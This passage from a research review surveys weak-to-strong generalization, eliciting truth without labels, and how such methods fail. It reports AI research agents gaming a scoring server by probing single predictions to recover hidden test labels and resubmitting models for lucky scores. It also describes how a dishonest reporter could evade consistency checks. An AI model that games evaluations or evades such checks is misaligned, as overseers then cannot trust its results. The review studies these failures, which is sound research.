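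A third version combined the two kinds of mistake. The supervisor that saw 300 numbers was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers flipped up to 10% of its labels at random, which would leave about 74% correct. The student got back to roughly the supervisor's original 80% but no higher, because it had removed the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

The next test finetuned whole models on three of the language datasets. One set of labels came from a small model as usual. For the others, the researchers started with correct labels and flipped the same number of them, but chose different questions each time:

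- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was most confidently right

PGR varied "wildly" between these sets of labels, with and without the confidence loss, though the sets were equally accurate. When the labels contained a small model's mistakes, students often improved for a while and then began to learn the mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this effect. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the mistakes much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

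A PGR score therefore depends on the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes as well as on the models and the training method. Burns and colleagues point out that an experimenter can easily choose mistakes that give good results, but that results with random noise are little evidence of what would happen with human supervisors.

Their last experiment made it trivial for the model to imitate the supervisor. They added a sentence to every prompt. In that sentence, the speaker gives the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and asks what the model thinks. The table gives the average PGR.

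| Training | Original tasks | Supervisor's verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain finetuning, the student imitated the supervisor almost perfectly. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much that the average gain is hard to distinguish from zero. This is probably because a student can learn to copy a word from the prompt before the confidence loss reaches full weight, and the loss then reinforces the copied answer.

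This is an extreme case, in which the supervisor's verdicts are trivial for the student to predict, because real reviewers' verdicts don't appear in the prompt. A model that has read a great deal of human writing probably falls somewhere between this case and the original experiments, but these results alone don't show where.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which both models learn a linear function of fixed internal representations. It measures how far the student's predictions fall short of the strong ceiling's.

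Suppose a program's correct score is *a* + *b*, where *a* depends on whether the program runs, *b* depends on whether it is secure, and the two are uncorrelated. The supervisor represents only *a*, so its best prediction is *a*. The student represents both, but when it trains on the supervisor's scores, it gives *b* no weight, because security doesn't help predict those scores. It therefore falls short of the ceiling by exactly *b*.

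Xue and colleagues prove that, in general, the shortfall depends on the overlap between what the supervisor's main representations miss and what the student's main representations cover. This is awkward for elicitation because the overlap is the knowledge that only the student has, which the developer wants to bring out. The student does correct mistakes that don't match its own main representations. It may fit these mistakes perfectly in training and still not repeat them on new questions.

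Finetuning a whole language model is more complicated than this, and the large students in the GPT-4 experiments did answer many questions that their supervisors couldn't. But the theory has some predictive value, since the measured overlap correlated strongly with how well students did across 8 datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 large language models. Calculating the overlap requires no labels for the task, but it does require the supervisor's internal representations, which a human reviewer can't provide.

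Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, apply similar reasoning to the choice of supervisor. For a student that learns linearly, they split each supervisor's error into a part the student learns and a part it filters out. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when the largest supervisor errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 when they don't. So a careless reviewer whose mistakes follow no pattern could be a better supervisor than a more accurate one who always misses the same flaw.

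Li and Cai prove that the supervisor's and student's predictions are sometimes not enough to tell these cases apart, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the student can represent only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

| The truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
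|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first row, the student dropped something the supervisor got right, and in the second it dropped a mistake. Each model makes the same predictions in both rows, so without correct labels nobody can tell whether the student improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai also show that the missing information is limited, so a modest number of correct labels can sometimes supply it.

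### A confident and consistent imitator

Predictable supervisor mistakes matter because neither confidence nor consistency rules out imitation. A student that predicts its supervisor perfectly can be confident in every prediction. For example, it can be 99% sure that a hesitant reviewer will mark a program correct without being sure that the program is correct.

The confidence loss doesn't penalize such a student. Suppose the supervisor gives a true statement the hard label "false". An honest student that puts 95% on "true" has a loss of about 3.0 in ordinary finetuning. With the confidence loss at *α* = 0.75, its loss falls by about three quarters, to about 0.79. A student that perfectly imitates the supervisor has a loss of zero in both cases, because its own answer matches the label. Imitation still has the lower loss, so the method can succeed only if training reaches the truthful answers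 first and stays there, which again requires the truth to be easier to find.

Consistency might seem harder to fake. Christiano and colleagues note that a human simulator considers each situation separately, so comparing its answers across situations might expose it. Suppose people expect a theft to succeed, but the camera still shows the diamond. They would conclude that either the vault's defences worked or someone tampered with the camera. A human simulator treats these as competing explanations, so when it rates one as more likely, it rates the other as less likely. That negative correlation would look suspicious if the predictor had expected the camera to show the diamond all along.

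They also describe how a reporter could pass this check. It could start with the human simulator's answers, identify the correlations that would expose it, and adjust the answers to cancel them. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong, but a model much smaller than the predictor might be able to do that.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that requires similar situations to get similar answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a fake screen might go up in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a person watching the footage no longer notices it. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has barely changed, while the direct translator's answer stays the same.

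It is hard to decide which situations are similar. The distance between the predictor's activations is the obvious measure, but it can be misleading. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting a single "not" changes the activations only slightly even though the situation is completely different, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply.

Other proposals penalize any reporter whose internals help a second model predict people. The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers as an unscrambled one but is useless to the second model.

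These worst-case counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter could exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Each extra check also makes the dishonest reporter more complicated, and an imperfect check is enough if it makes honesty the easier solution. However, the checks researchers have used, such as contrast pairs and paraphrases, are much simpler than these, and a plain imitator can pass them.

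### Are human mistakes like this?

Because people contradict themselves, a consistency objective penalizes a student that imitates them faithfully, but the student can still learn their usual mistakes. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 programs with the same flawed folder check, accepts 90 of them, and rejects the other 10 on more attentive days. If the student has to treat the programs alike, accepting them all contradicts 10 labels and rejecting them all contradicts 90, so the labels favor accepting them all, even though the 10 rejections were correct.

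Contradictions between different kinds of question are more useful. The same reviewer might accept the "/safedir" program but, when asked whether it would open a file in "/safedir_private", work through the code and say yes. A consistent student must overrule one of these answers. If the training data contain many specific questions of this kind that people answer reliably, calling the program flawed becomes the smaller correction. But someone has to think to ask those questions, and the consistency check has to connect them to the overall verdict. Checks that only negate or rephrase the original question don't do this.

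A second reply is that human mistakes may be harder to represent than the truth, since they depend on what a person knows, notices and assumes. This is plausible for mistakes caused by tiredness or a misread line, but those are close to random, and students already filter out random mistakes well. In pretraining, the student probably already learned to represent the mistakes that most programmers make, so the difficulty of modelling people mainly protects it from the least harmful mistakes.

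In the earlier description-length calculation, a 100-bit advantage for the truth lasted for about 210 labels when 10% of them were wrong. If the student can reuse what it already knows about people, that advantage could be much smaller. A 20-bit advantage would last for only about 43 labels.

Experiments with human labels could test this directly, but the most relevant results on these methods don't. People made the ChatGPT comparisons, but Burns and colleagues treated those judgements as the correct labels and again used a small model as the supervisor. The model did much better than five human annotators at judging which blog post a man wrote, but that comparison didn't show whether a student trained on the annotators' answers would copy their mistakes.

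Burns and colleagues suggest having people with a third-grade education label questions for the strongest models. A good version of this test would use questions with known answers that many people get wrong for the same reason. Researchers could then train strong models on three equally accurate sets of labels, one with people's mistakes, one with a small model's mistakes and one with random mistakes. If the strong models copied people's mistakes more often than the small model's, the results from using small models as supervisors would be too optimistic.

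The other known weakness of small supervisors is that the student's pretraining data may include good human answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues checked this with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise linear probes on two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other 64.2% against 74.9%, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. A student can therefore use knowledge that nobody had put into words for it. But there is no more reason to expect the DINO models to represent their supervisor's mistakes than to expect a language model to, so the experiment doesn't address the problem of imitation.

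How many predictable mistakes would be too many? Christiano and colleagues reason that if training needs 10,000 labels to find the honest reporter, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The experiments with small supervisors were much more forgiving than that, since students improved on labels that were wrong far more often. Christiano and colleagues also suggest several ways to reduce the damage:

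- Penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better.
- Have a second model point out how the person might be wrong before the person decides.
- Look for the few labels with the most influence on the reporter's behaviour, and check those again or discard them.

The first wouldn't help with the "/safedir" program, because the reviewer was sure. The second might, since a model trained to criticise code found that flaw.

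### Training a model to ignore a stated opinion

When the prompt contains the user's opinion, a developer can use consistency training to discourage the model from repeating it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a user's stated preference for a wrong answer and trained the model to answer as it had before. The targets came from the model itself, so this step needed no correct labels.

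Chua and colleagues had introduced this method, which trains the model's output. Irpan and colleagues added a second method, which trains the activations. It pushes the activations on the part of the prompt after the opinion towards those the original model had on the question without the opinion.

They trained on three sets of questions and tested on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

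| Model | No extra training | Consistent outputs | Consistent activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The open Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model that already resisted suggestions fairly well, improved by 3 points with the first method and hardly at all with the second. Every model's accuracy on the plain questions stayed within 2.5 points of its original level.

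Irpan and colleagues also trained the models on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. Accuracy on plain questions changed by less than 2 points for three of the Gemma models, but it fell from 90.3% to 66.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most capable student lost the most, whereas the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes would suggest the opposite. It may have learned the older model's way of answering as well as its errors, so this result and that finding aren't directly comparable.

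In the sycophancy test, the user's suggestion was always wrong, in both training and testing, so a model could have scored well by learning to avoid whatever the user suggested. Testing on prompts with correct suggestions would show whether it had. The result for activations is somewhat more reassuring, because that method trains the model to process the question as if the suggestion weren't there. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B without any training, replacing the activations on the prompt with those from the same question without the suggestion raised the rate of avoiding the suggested answer from 49% to 86%.

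Consistency training could probably undo much of the damage in the experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, since deleting one sentence gives a clean version of each question. In the "/safedir" example, the prompt doesn't contain the reviewer's opinion, so there is nothing to delete. If the student infers what a reviewer would say, it will do so for the plain question too, and consistency training would then teach it to give that answer more reliably.

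## Salient features other than truth, one-sided data and unanswerable questions

Features other than a supervisor's opinion can also compete with truth. A search without labels may pick up a text's politics, tone or length instead, and a confidence or consistency objective doesn't penalize it for doing so. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published the broadest test so far of how these methods perform when such features are present. They argue that earlier evaluations were too easy because no feature was more salient than truth, about half of the answers were true, and the model could answer every question. They built new datasets that each lack one of these properties.

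### The methods and their ceilings

The experiments used the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for the tests of salient features and one-sided mathematics data, the one with 70 billion for the unanswerable questions, and both for judging sequences of computer commands. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, correct labels for a much easier task, or both.

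- Prompting took the model's log-probability for "true" minus its log-probability for "false" as the score. The prompt contained no examples, randomly labelled examples, or examples that the model had labelled itself by bootstrapping.
- CCS and PCA looked for a probe using unlabelled contrast pairs.
- The easy-to-hard probe learned only from correctly labelled comparisons of two numbers.
- A combined probe minimized the CCS loss on the hard task plus an ordinary loss on the number comparisons.
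- Ensembles added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or principal components.

There were two ceilings: a prompt with correctly labelled examples of the hard task, and a probe trained on such examples.

The team gave the unsupervised probes help that a developer wouldn't have. It took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems, and it used correct labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". But that layer may have been a poor choice for the other tasks, since Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe transfers depends strongly on the layer.

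### A professor, exclamation marks and the past tense

In the first test, the model saw a mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and judged the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. For example, they added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" followed by that solution's answer.

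| Feature of the chosen solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 points |
| It has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changed by less than 5 points |
| It is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The problems, the model and the methods stayed the same, so the differences must come from the features. Their order is also what one would expect if salience were the cause, since language models' answers often follow opinions stated in a prompt, while the tense of a calculation hardly affects what a model has to predict. Canavan and colleagues therefore suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient feature.

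But nobody measured salience separately, and three features would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. The professor's opinion also differs from the other features in being evidence about the answer. Professors are usually right about grade-school mathematics, so a model that was unsure of the answer might reasonably come to believe the professor. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would then become less accurate too, even though no other feature had displaced truth. Replacing the professor with someone who has no expertise would help to separate these explanations, because the opinion would be just as visible in the prompt but the model would have less reason to believe it.

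The team also tried Cluster-Norm, which subtracts averages within groups of similar pairs, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. It had worked better against Alice's opinion of film reviews, which was always "positive" or "negative", so the prompts fell naturally into two groups. The professor's opinion was a different number in each problem, so the grouping may have followed something else, such as the subject of the problem.

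### The question changes but the answers don't

Canavan and colleagues also used two existing datasets in which each text has two properties, and changed only what the prompt asked about. This is a better test of salience because the text stays the same.

LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels when the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing. This was still true of every method except the ensembles of principal components when the question was whether the statement was factually correct.

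The same thing happened with Civil Comments, a set of readers' comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

For CCS, this isn't surprising, because the question in the prompt affects the activations but doesn't appear in the loss.

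Another possible explanation for the result on LIAR is that the methods followed political leaning because the model knew little about whether the claims were true. Political claims often depend on a particular vote or statistic, which a model with 8 billion parameters may not know. The result on Civil Comments is more convincing, because the model can surely recognize a sexually explicit comment.

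### When every training example is correct

CCS depends on balanced data because of the averages it subtracts from the "yes" texts and the "no" texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that, along the truth direction, every true text lies at +1 and every false text at −1. The question is "Is this solution correct?", and a fraction *π* of the training solutions are correct. The "yes" texts then average 2*π* − 1, and the "no" texts average 1 − 2*π*. After the subtraction, the "yes" text minus the "no" text is

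4(1 − *π*) for a correct solution and −4*π* for an incorrect one.

The variance of this difference over the training set is 16*π*(1 − *π*). It is 4 when half of the solutions are correct, about 0.16 when 99% are, and zero when all are correct or all are incorrect. One-sided data therefore gives a search for confident, opposite answers little basis for selecting the truth direction. But a correct solution still lies 4 units from an incorrect one whatever the value of *π*, so anyone who already knew the direction could use it to rank new solutions perfectly.

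In this example, it makes no difference whether the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, but it made a large difference in the experiment. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA only on correct GSM8K solutions, both did significantly worse than with balanced data. Both did about as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions. The team calls this surprising.

One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more. Some contain an absurd step, and a small model would mistake others for correct, so they may still be spread along the truth direction, while correct solutions may look much alike. Another possibility is that the search works better on false claims. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by training on correct solutions but asking "Is this solution wrong?", which makes every claim false. If the search still failed, the lack of variety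 among correct solutions would be the more likely cause.

The success with incorrect solutions won't help a developer looking for rare failures, because most of the training examples will be fine. The team tested a case like this with sequences of ten computer commands. In training, 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and the rest were malicious. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. This probe wasn't trained on the commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it.

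The unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced commands. The team's post about the experiments, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, attributes this to salient features such as answer length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also lists length among the confounders that earlier studies found for truth probes.

Even the 0.87 may be an overestimate. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A probe that detected only the weaker model's style could rank those safe sequences above all the malicious ones and order the rest at random. Its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, even though it used no information about what the commands do.

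One-sided data are much less of a problem when labels are available. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten examples of each. Training sets with hundreds or more negative examples were very unbalanced, but they raised the average AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by about 0.05 on both tasks, compared with sets that had equally few negative and positive examples. So a developer who can find and verify a few malicious sequences is in a much better position than one who has none, even if safe sequences still vastly outnumber them.

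Canavan and colleagues suggest that a developer without labels could use a rough classifier, such as the model's answers to a plain prompt, to select a more balanced training set. This may help little when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs are flawed, and the classifier flags 8 of those along with 99 sound programs. Training on all 107 flagged programs and an equal number of unflagged ones raises the share of flawed programs from 1% to just under 4%. They add that the rough classifier could itself follow a salient feature other than truth.

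### Confident answers to questions without one

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know, and a good method should be uncertain about them. To test this, the team mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between.

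The team measured this with what it calls relative confidence. Let *G* be the scores on mathematics and *P* the scores on politics, with averages *μ*_G and *μ*_P. In an equal mixture of the two, the variance is

½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²,

and relative confidence is the share contributed by the first term. The table shows how it behaves when half of the mathematics scores are −1 and half are +1.

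| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half −0.5, half +0.5 | 80% |
| Half −1, half +1 | 50% |
| All 4 | 11% |

Every method without correct labels for the mixed data scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the average score is the same for both subjects, a value below 60% means the political scores were more than four fifths as spread out as the mathematics scores.

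As the last row of the table shows, a low value can also mean that the two subjects got very different average scores. This happened with CCS, whose probe mainly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting failed in the other way, classifying the mathematics well but treating the political claims as ordinary facts, and it ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well on both subjects, so the model's activations contained the information needed to treat them differently.

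Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and that its subjects differ so much that they were easy to separate. But the CCS loss would encourage overconfidence on a more natural mixture too. A probe that gives both halves of a pair 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, which is 100 times the loss of 0.0025 for a probe that arbitrarily picks a side and gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The confidence loss used in finetuning has a similar effect, because it turns a student model's uncertain answer into a firm "true" or "false" before training the student on it.

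The easy-to-hard probe was overconfident for a different reason. Its training didn't reward confidence on political claims, but every number comparison in its training data was either true or false, so none called for a score in the middle.

### Combining many probes

If truth is the second or tenth most salient feature, a search that stops at the first will miss it. Canavan and colleagues hoped an ensemble of probes might still include it. In one version, they added probes one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the training examples.

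With random probes, this procedure may well reinforce the problem. Random directions all partly pick up whichever feature makes the activations vary most, so their consensus will tend to follow that feature. Principal components are uncorrelated on the training data, so an ensemble of them may depend less on any one feature. This could be why these ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR. But they didn't avoid toxicity on Civil Comments, and a developer without labels couldn't have known in advance which dataset the ensembles would work on.

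The team also tried giving every probe's scores the same variance, so that the most variable direction couldn't dominate the ensemble. This made the results worse in the test with the professor.

### Adding easy questions with correct labels

A few easy questions with known answers could show which of several salient features is truth. In another version of the ensemble, each probe's weight depended on its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe that scored 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one that scored 0.6. The combined probe included the same comparisons directly in its loss.

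Both approaches sometimes beat the older methods, but neither did so reliably. On the commands, combining easy labels with an unsupervised search made performance worse. With the larger model and mostly safe training data, the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and adding the CCS loss lowered it to 0.75 or less.

Training the easy-to-hard probe on several more sets of simple statements from *The Geometry of Truth* didn't seem to help either. In preliminary tests on the mathematics problems with added features, the probe did about as well as before. These statements can't train a probe to ignore a professor's opinion, because they never contain an opinion that conflicts with the truth.

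Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such conflicts by giving Llama 3.3 70B simple problems with an instruction about the answer's format, such as putting it in square brackets. The correct answer broke the instruction, while the wrong answer followed it. A probe trained on plain facts about cities and translations had an AUROC of 0.07, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. A version trained on the same facts in a chat format scored 0.11.

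They then trained a probe on similar facts plus yes-or-no questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer. These questions were still easy, but the true answer was now the disobedient one. The new probe scored 1.00 on the test with the brackets, as expected, since its training targeted this confusion. It also did better on a less similar test, in which the model was told to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Its AUROC there was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the chat-format probe trained only on plain facts.

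So easy labels can help if they include cases where truth conflicts with the feature that the method might find instead. A developer could write easy sums that a professor gets wrong, or collect well-known facts that favour each political party, but would have to guess the rival features in advance. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for obedience, the likelihood of the text, and the beliefs of the character that the model is playing. With Gemma 4 31B, one older probe handled all three almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when true and false answers both followed a prompt for one of the characters. This suggests that the probe was tracking another feature that nobody had identified.

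### Methods the stress test left out

Canavan and colleagues did no finetuning and tested none of the confidence losses from weak-to-strong training. They didn't run ICM either, although bootstrapped prompting gives similar results with less compute. Their models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and those newer models may represent truth more clearly.

Training on weak labels might avoid some of these failures, because even partly wrong labels favour accuracy over political leaning if the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to politics. But if the supervisor tends to believe one party and doubt the other, its labels on 100 political statements might match the statements' accuracy in 60 cases and their political leaning in 70. Training would then favour predicting political leaning, and once the student had learned to do that, a confidence loss would reinforce it.

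## Checking the result when no correct labels exist

Suppose a student has learned to predict the political leaning of statements instead of their accuracy. It may still be confident and consistent, and match most of the weak labels it was trained on, in which case a developer without correct labels would see nothing wrong.

Methods that work without labels are most useful on tasks where nobody has correct answers, but without those answers nobody can measure the methods' accuracy. A method can therefore fail without anyone noticing, which Canavan and colleagues call a silent failure. For example, a monitor might look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it reports no problems, the systems may be behaving well or the monitor may be useless, and its inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". High scores on standard datasets are little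 evidence that a method will work on such tasks, because those datasets lack the difficulties that made the methods fail in the stress tests. Canavan and colleagues add that real tasks could also pose difficulties that their own datasets lack.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* leaves open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error without labels. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for properties that the right answers should have. These answers should differ from the supervisor's where the supervisor is wrong, be consistent, and come naturally to the model, so that eliciting them doesn't require changing it much. But without correct labels, a developer can measure only how often the student disagrees with its supervisor, not whether it disagrees where the supervisor is wrong. The other two properties don't single out the right answers, because predictions of political leaning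 could also be consistent and come naturally to the model.

### Choices that used correct labels

Confidence losses, CCS, ICM and rewards for certainty don't train on correct labels for the task, but experimenters often used such labels to set them up.

| Choice | What experimenters used | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of a CCS probe means "true" | The end that scored higher on correct labels | The end that agrees more with the weak labels |
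| Which layer to probe | The layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems | The layer with the lowest CCS loss |
| Share of answers the confidence loss treats as true | Half, on datasets balanced using correct labels | The share in the weak labels |
| Weight *α* of the confidence loss | Results on development tasks with known answers | A value carried over from such tasks |
| When to stop rewarding self-certainty | Highest accuracy on validation problems | A number of steps fixed in advance |
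| Which TruthfulQA labels contradict each other in ICM | Whether the answers were true | Contradictions that follow from the wording alone |

Some of these choices are easy to make without correct labels. Suppose a CCS probe is 80% accurate when its answers are the right way round, its supervisor is 60% accurate, and their errors are independent. The two will agree on 56% of questions, or on 44% if the probe's answers are reversed. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely hide that difference. Burns, Ye and colleagues also made some choices without labels, training each CCS probe ten times and keeping the version with the lowest loss.

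Other substitutes for correct labels bring back the problem they were meant to solve. Choosing *α* by fit to held-out weak labels would usually give zero, and choosing it by the student's confidence would tend to give the largest value tried. Likewise, the layer with the lowest CCS loss may be the one where some feature other than truth is clearest.

A developer can also choose settings by reasoning about them. Yao and colleagues set *α* to 0.2, well below the original 0.5 or 0.75, because they trained on small batches and expected the confidence term to be unstable. EleutherAI processed one example at a time, so it couldn't balance each batch. It instead set the threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions. Developers can make such choices without correct labels, but they would need correct labels to check whether the choices were good.

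The remaining option is to tune a method on tasks with known answers and use the same settings on a task without known answers. Burns and colleagues' held-out tasks were a partial test of this approach. It works only if the new task resembles the old ones in the ways that determine which settings work well.

### Nine agents and a score to improve

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents search for better ways to train on weak labels and scored the agents' attempts against correct labels. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

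Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier approaches:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, starting from the student's own answers
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR score any number of times.

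Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | Main signals | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | Agreement between a CCS probe and the weak labels, then the student's confidence and consistency | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | The supervisor's confidence, and how strong and stable the base model's preference is across prompts | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Whether examples with similar activations have the same weak label | 0.75 |
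| MDL curriculum | The supervisor's confidence | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | How much the loss on each example falls during training | 0.62 |

The best of these combines most of the ideas behind confidence and consistency objectives. It starts with a CCS probe, choosing the layer by the probe's loss and the direction by the weak labels. It then finetunes the student on the weak labels, mostly using examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree. Next, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves the weights in the directions that raise a score on unlabelled examples. If *p* is the probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and *r* is the probability that B is better when B comes first, the score is

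(1 − |*p* − (1 − *r*)|) × |2*p* − 1|.

The first factor rewards giving the same verdict in both orders, and the second rewards confidence. A student that gives A a probability of 0.9 in both orders has *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, and scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16. The final prediction combines 16 students trained this way.

This is encouraging for confidence and consistency, but the method has too many parts to tell from its PGR how much either contributed. A student that always confidently preferred the longer reply would also score highly on the formula, so the method still relies on the probe and the weak labels to bring the student close to the right feature first.

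### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the worse result on code to the method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there.

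They also tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and judgements of which reply was more helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. EM posterior had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97, although Anthropic's shorter account describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method. The production result therefore doesn't show whether the best method would have worked.

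EM posterior corrects weak labels using the base model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and didn't let the model reason first. A developer without correct labels might not have noticed that the method had stopped working.

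### What repeated scoring does

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Some trained many copies of a student with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

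Agents even recovered test labels by changing single predictions and checking how the score moved. With 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, changing one prediction moves PGR by 0.005, up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the scoring, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Testing on different or harder problems didn't reliably expose gaming, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well there.

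Honest use of the scores also inflates results. If 150 methods were each 70% accurate and made independent mistakes on those 1,000 questions, luck alone would make the best-scoring one appear about 3.8 points more accurate than it is, adding 0.19 to its PGR. Real methods share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. One round of such luck couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the mathematics result also suggests that much of the gain was real.

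However, the scores also led the agents to methods that suited these particular models and data. The finished methods run without correct labels, but the search for them relied on correct labels throughout. The result of 0.97 therefore shows that a successful method exists for this task, but a developer with only weak labels would have had no score to guide the search.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took more precautions. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, which public tests can measure. The researchers chose among the leading methods with one hidden test, then judged the winner with a separate audit that played no part in any choice. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get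 a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their best result, chosen from about 150 scored methods, is "biased upwards".

### Checks a developer could still make

EleutherAI concluded from its own uneven results that people supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set". Even if a student generalizes as hoped, verifying that it did requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. For programs, experts could spend days running and attacking each one instead of reading it once.

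Such a set would be small. Chen and colleagues used 200 to 300 questions per test to check that training hadn't damaged a model's general abilities, and they calculate that this check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If 1% of programs were flawed, a random sample of 200 would include only about two flawed ones.

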